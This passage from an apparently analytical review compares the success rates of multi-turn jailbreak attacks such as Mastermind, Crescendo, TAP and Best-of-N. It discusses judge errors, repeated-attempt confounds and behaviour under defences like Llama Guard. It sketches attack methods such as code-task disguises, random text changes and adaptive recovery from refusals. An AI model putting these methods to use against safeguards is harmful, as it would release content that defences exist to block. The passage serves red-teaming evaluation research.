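The full system clearly outperforms the executor alone, by 36 points with an interval of roughly 18 to 54. The effects of the individual steps are much less certain. For the controller, the part most closely connected with recovery, the interval calculated the same way runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 30.

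If every version faced the same 50 requests, comparing results request by request is more sensitive. In the most favourable case, the controller added five successes and lost none of the earlier ones. If it made no real difference, a split at least that one-sided would still happen about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. For the planner's eight additional successes, again assuming no losses, the figure is 0.8%, well below the cut-off. The controller may well help, but 50 requests are too few to show it.

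The 30% also comes from a context-aware attack rather than a fixed chain, because the executor on its own already reads the replies and writes each message in response. The table therefore shows what planning and correction add to that attack. The stored strategies make the last step harder to interpret. The program evaluates each combination by running a conversation with the target, so an attack that tries several combinations also gets several conversations. The reported success rates don't separate the effect of better strategies from the effect of more attempts.

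Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the table. When the researchers varied the number of stored strategies, the system with none succeeded on about 36% of requests, compared with 56% in the table. The setups may have differed in some other way, but the 20-point gap is twice the apparent effect of the controller.

### Differences between whole attacks

Li and colleagues also compared Mastermind with four other attacks on 15 models and 200 HarmBench requests. Mastermind succeeded 87% of the time on average, X-Teaming 70%, Siren 55%, Crescendo 37% and ActorAttack 31%. Crescendo averaged only six points more than the mostly scripted ActorAttack, which did better on six of the 15 models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. X-Teaming and Crescendo both adapt to every reply, but their averages are 33 points apart. Whether an attack adapts therefore explains little of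 the variation in these success rates.

The choice of requests also had a large effect. Five of the models were also tested on 60 requests from StrongREJECT, which is a request collection as well as a scoring method. On those five models, Crescendo averaged 35% on the HarmBench requests and 79% on the StrongREJECT ones, while ActorAttack averaged 32% and 68%. X-Teaming led Crescendo by 41 points on HarmBench but only three on StrongREJECT, so the benefit of its planning looks huge on one set of requests and almost negligible on the other.

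The gap between similar attacks varies from paper to paper. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports success rates on AdvBench requests of 88.1% for X-Teaming and 79.8% for ActorBreaker, a difference of about eight points. The corresponding gap in the Mastermind paper's HarmBench results is 39 points. *Break Me If You Can* also reports that X-Teaming needed slightly fewer queries per success, 9.5 compared with 11.7 for ActorBreaker, including queries to the attacker's own model.

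Different budgets may explain some of these disagreements. The Mastermind paper reports 28% for ActorAttack on GPT-4o and 16% on GPT-5, close to the 30.8% and 15.1% that Zhang and colleagues found with a limited budget. With their generous budget, the same attack reached 64.8% and 35.2%. The match could be a coincidence, since the judges and request samples differed.

### More attempts or better attempts

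*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) attributes much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks to repeated attempts. An attacker who sends five messages gets five replies, any of which might contain the forbidden answer. Comparing the result with that of a single prompt therefore mixes up the benefit of a conversation with the benefit of trying more often.

*AutoAdv* (2025) shows how large this effect could be. It reports success rates of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and credits the improvement to the attacker's ability to learn from the replies. But if a single attempt works 35% of the time, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time:

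1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88

That is slightly more than the reported 86%, and it assumes no learning. Since real attempts aren't fully independent, adaptation may still have helped, but comparing five turns with one can't show how much.

Some models answer forbidden requests if someone asks often enough. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and counted a request as answered if any reply succeeded. They raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 2.0. The success rate was 83%, compared with a reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study that used a different judge. But they also found that many of the requests weren't really harmful, which would make repetition look more effective than it is on requests a model should refuse.

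In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on 50 AdvBench requests at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sent each request to Llama 2 7B once, the success rate was zero by all three of their judges. After 100 attempts per request, it was 100% by a list of refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model with the StrongREJECT instructions. One author read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Many of the extra successes on the phrase list were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

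More attempts help the attacker, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed replies and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 failed attempts. A judge that seems accurate on single replies can therefore greatly overstate an attack's success rate when one passing reply is enough to count the attack as successful.

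Errors can distort comparisons even when each request gets one attempt. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly passes. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This would happen if TPR and FPR were 76% and 16% on one model, and 90% and 30% on the other. The same problem can arise between attacks, for example if a judge is easily fooled by the long, cooperative-sounding replies that one of them produces.

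Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of replies each method could use could reverse a ranking. On the small model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies, while a fixed story template called DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with only one. When each could use up to five, the template's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting method's fell to 16%. Limiting the rewriting method to five replies also reduced its starting points from five to one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of replies.

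### Adaptive and random attempts compared

A fairer test gives every attack the same number of calls to the target, as *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did for 11 attacks. Three of them use their calls in different ways. CodeAttack tries eight fixed templates that disguise the request as a programming task. Best-of-N repeatedly sends the request with random changes to the text. TAP uses a language model to revise its prompts based on the target's replies.

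The first four rows below come from tests with up to 100 calls on 200 HarmBench requests, and the last four from tests with up to 20 calls on 100 requests from another public collection, JailbreakBench. CodeAttack never uses more than eight calls.

| Target and maximum calls | CodeAttack (fixed templates) | Best-of-N (random changes) | TAP (revised from replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 91.5% |
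| GPT-4o, 100 | 89.0% | 54.5% | 85.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 100 | 89.5% | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 | 83.5% | 71.0% | 22.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 20 | 86% | 33% | 60% |
| GPT-5, 20 | 33% | 7% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 | 11% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 | 11% | 12% | 43% |

With 100 calls, random changes matched or beat TAP on three of the four models shown, and the fixed templates did at least as well as TAP on all of them. These results support the repeated-attempts explanation. But on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP did much better than random changes and clearly better than the templates. Reading the replies seems to have helped more against these stronger models, although TAP had almost no advantage over the templates on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

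The smaller budget may explain part of that shift, because random changes need many attempts to succeed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls and fell behind only later. On gpt-oss-20b, Best-of-N was far ahead in the 100-call test but far behind in the 20-call test. The judges also differed, with Llama Guard 4 used for the longer tests and GPT-4o for the shorter ones. Running Best-of-N on GPT-5 for 100 calls would show whether it catches up there too.

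In all of these tests, each prompt started a new conversation, so the target's context never included its earlier refusals. TAP used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones, but it didn't have to repair a conversation that had gone wrong. He et al. say their method doesn't yet cover multi-turn attacks.

Evidence also suggests that conversations have an advantage beyond extra attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts with multi-turn conversations on the same harmful requests, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations succeeded more often, and longer ones did better than shorter ones, which repeating the whole attack can't explain. But a six-turn attempt still uses six messages, and the benefit may come from spreading the request over several turns, which a fixed chain also does without any recovery.

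### Recovery under defences

If recovery helps an attack survive interference, it should help most against a defended model. Li and colleagues tested Mastermind on five models with three of the defences described earlier. Its average success rate was 92% without a defence, 80% with a self-reminder, 85% with SmoothLLM and 87% with Llama Guard 4. The self-reminder also lowered the average harmfulness rating from 3.87 to 3.24 out of 5, so the answers that got through were probably less useful.

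The self-reminder reduced the success rate by 21 points on GPT-4o but by only three on o3-mini. Llama Guard checked the whole conversation before each message reached the target, and the program treated a block as a refusal. Mastermind's controller could then respond as it would to any other refusal, which may explain why the guard had so little effect.

Another possible explanation is that the messages looked harmless to the guard. As with Gong and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, the results can't separate the two explanations, because Li and colleagues didn't test a fixed chain under any of the defences. Zhang and colleagues' combined attack still succeeded at least 79% of the time under three other defences, but they didn't test a fixed chain for comparison either.

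### When the target reasons before answering

Recovery also does not guarantee success against a different target model. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models on 100 JailbreakBench requests each, using TEMPEST, an attack that explores up to six conversations in parallel, drops the less promising ones and changes its approach when the target resists. Six of the models complied with at least 96% of the requests, and the other four complied with fewer.

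The biggest contrast was between two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The ordinary version answered 97% of the requests, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before replying, answered 42%. With 100 requests each, the 55-point difference is far too large to be chance. The conversations Young kept for analysis also averaged more turns per request on the reasoning version, 17.2 compared with 1.6 on the ordinary one.

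Young attributes the difference to extended reasoning, since the two versions have the same architecture and size. But the paper lists them as separate models, and differences in training could also have made one safer. The same DeepSeek model wrote the attacks and served as the main judge. A second judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with it on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. Most of the disagreements were over replies that only DeepSeek labeled harmful, so the reported success rates may be somewhat too high.

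The Mastermind paper by Li and colleagues reports smaller differences for another related pair, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as V3. Mastermind's success rate was 94% on V3 and 89% on R1. X-Teaming went from 79% to 70%, Crescendo from 28% to 25% and ActorAttack from 29% to 22%. ActorAttack, the most scripted of the four, lost seven points, more than Crescendo and Mastermind but less than X-Teaming.
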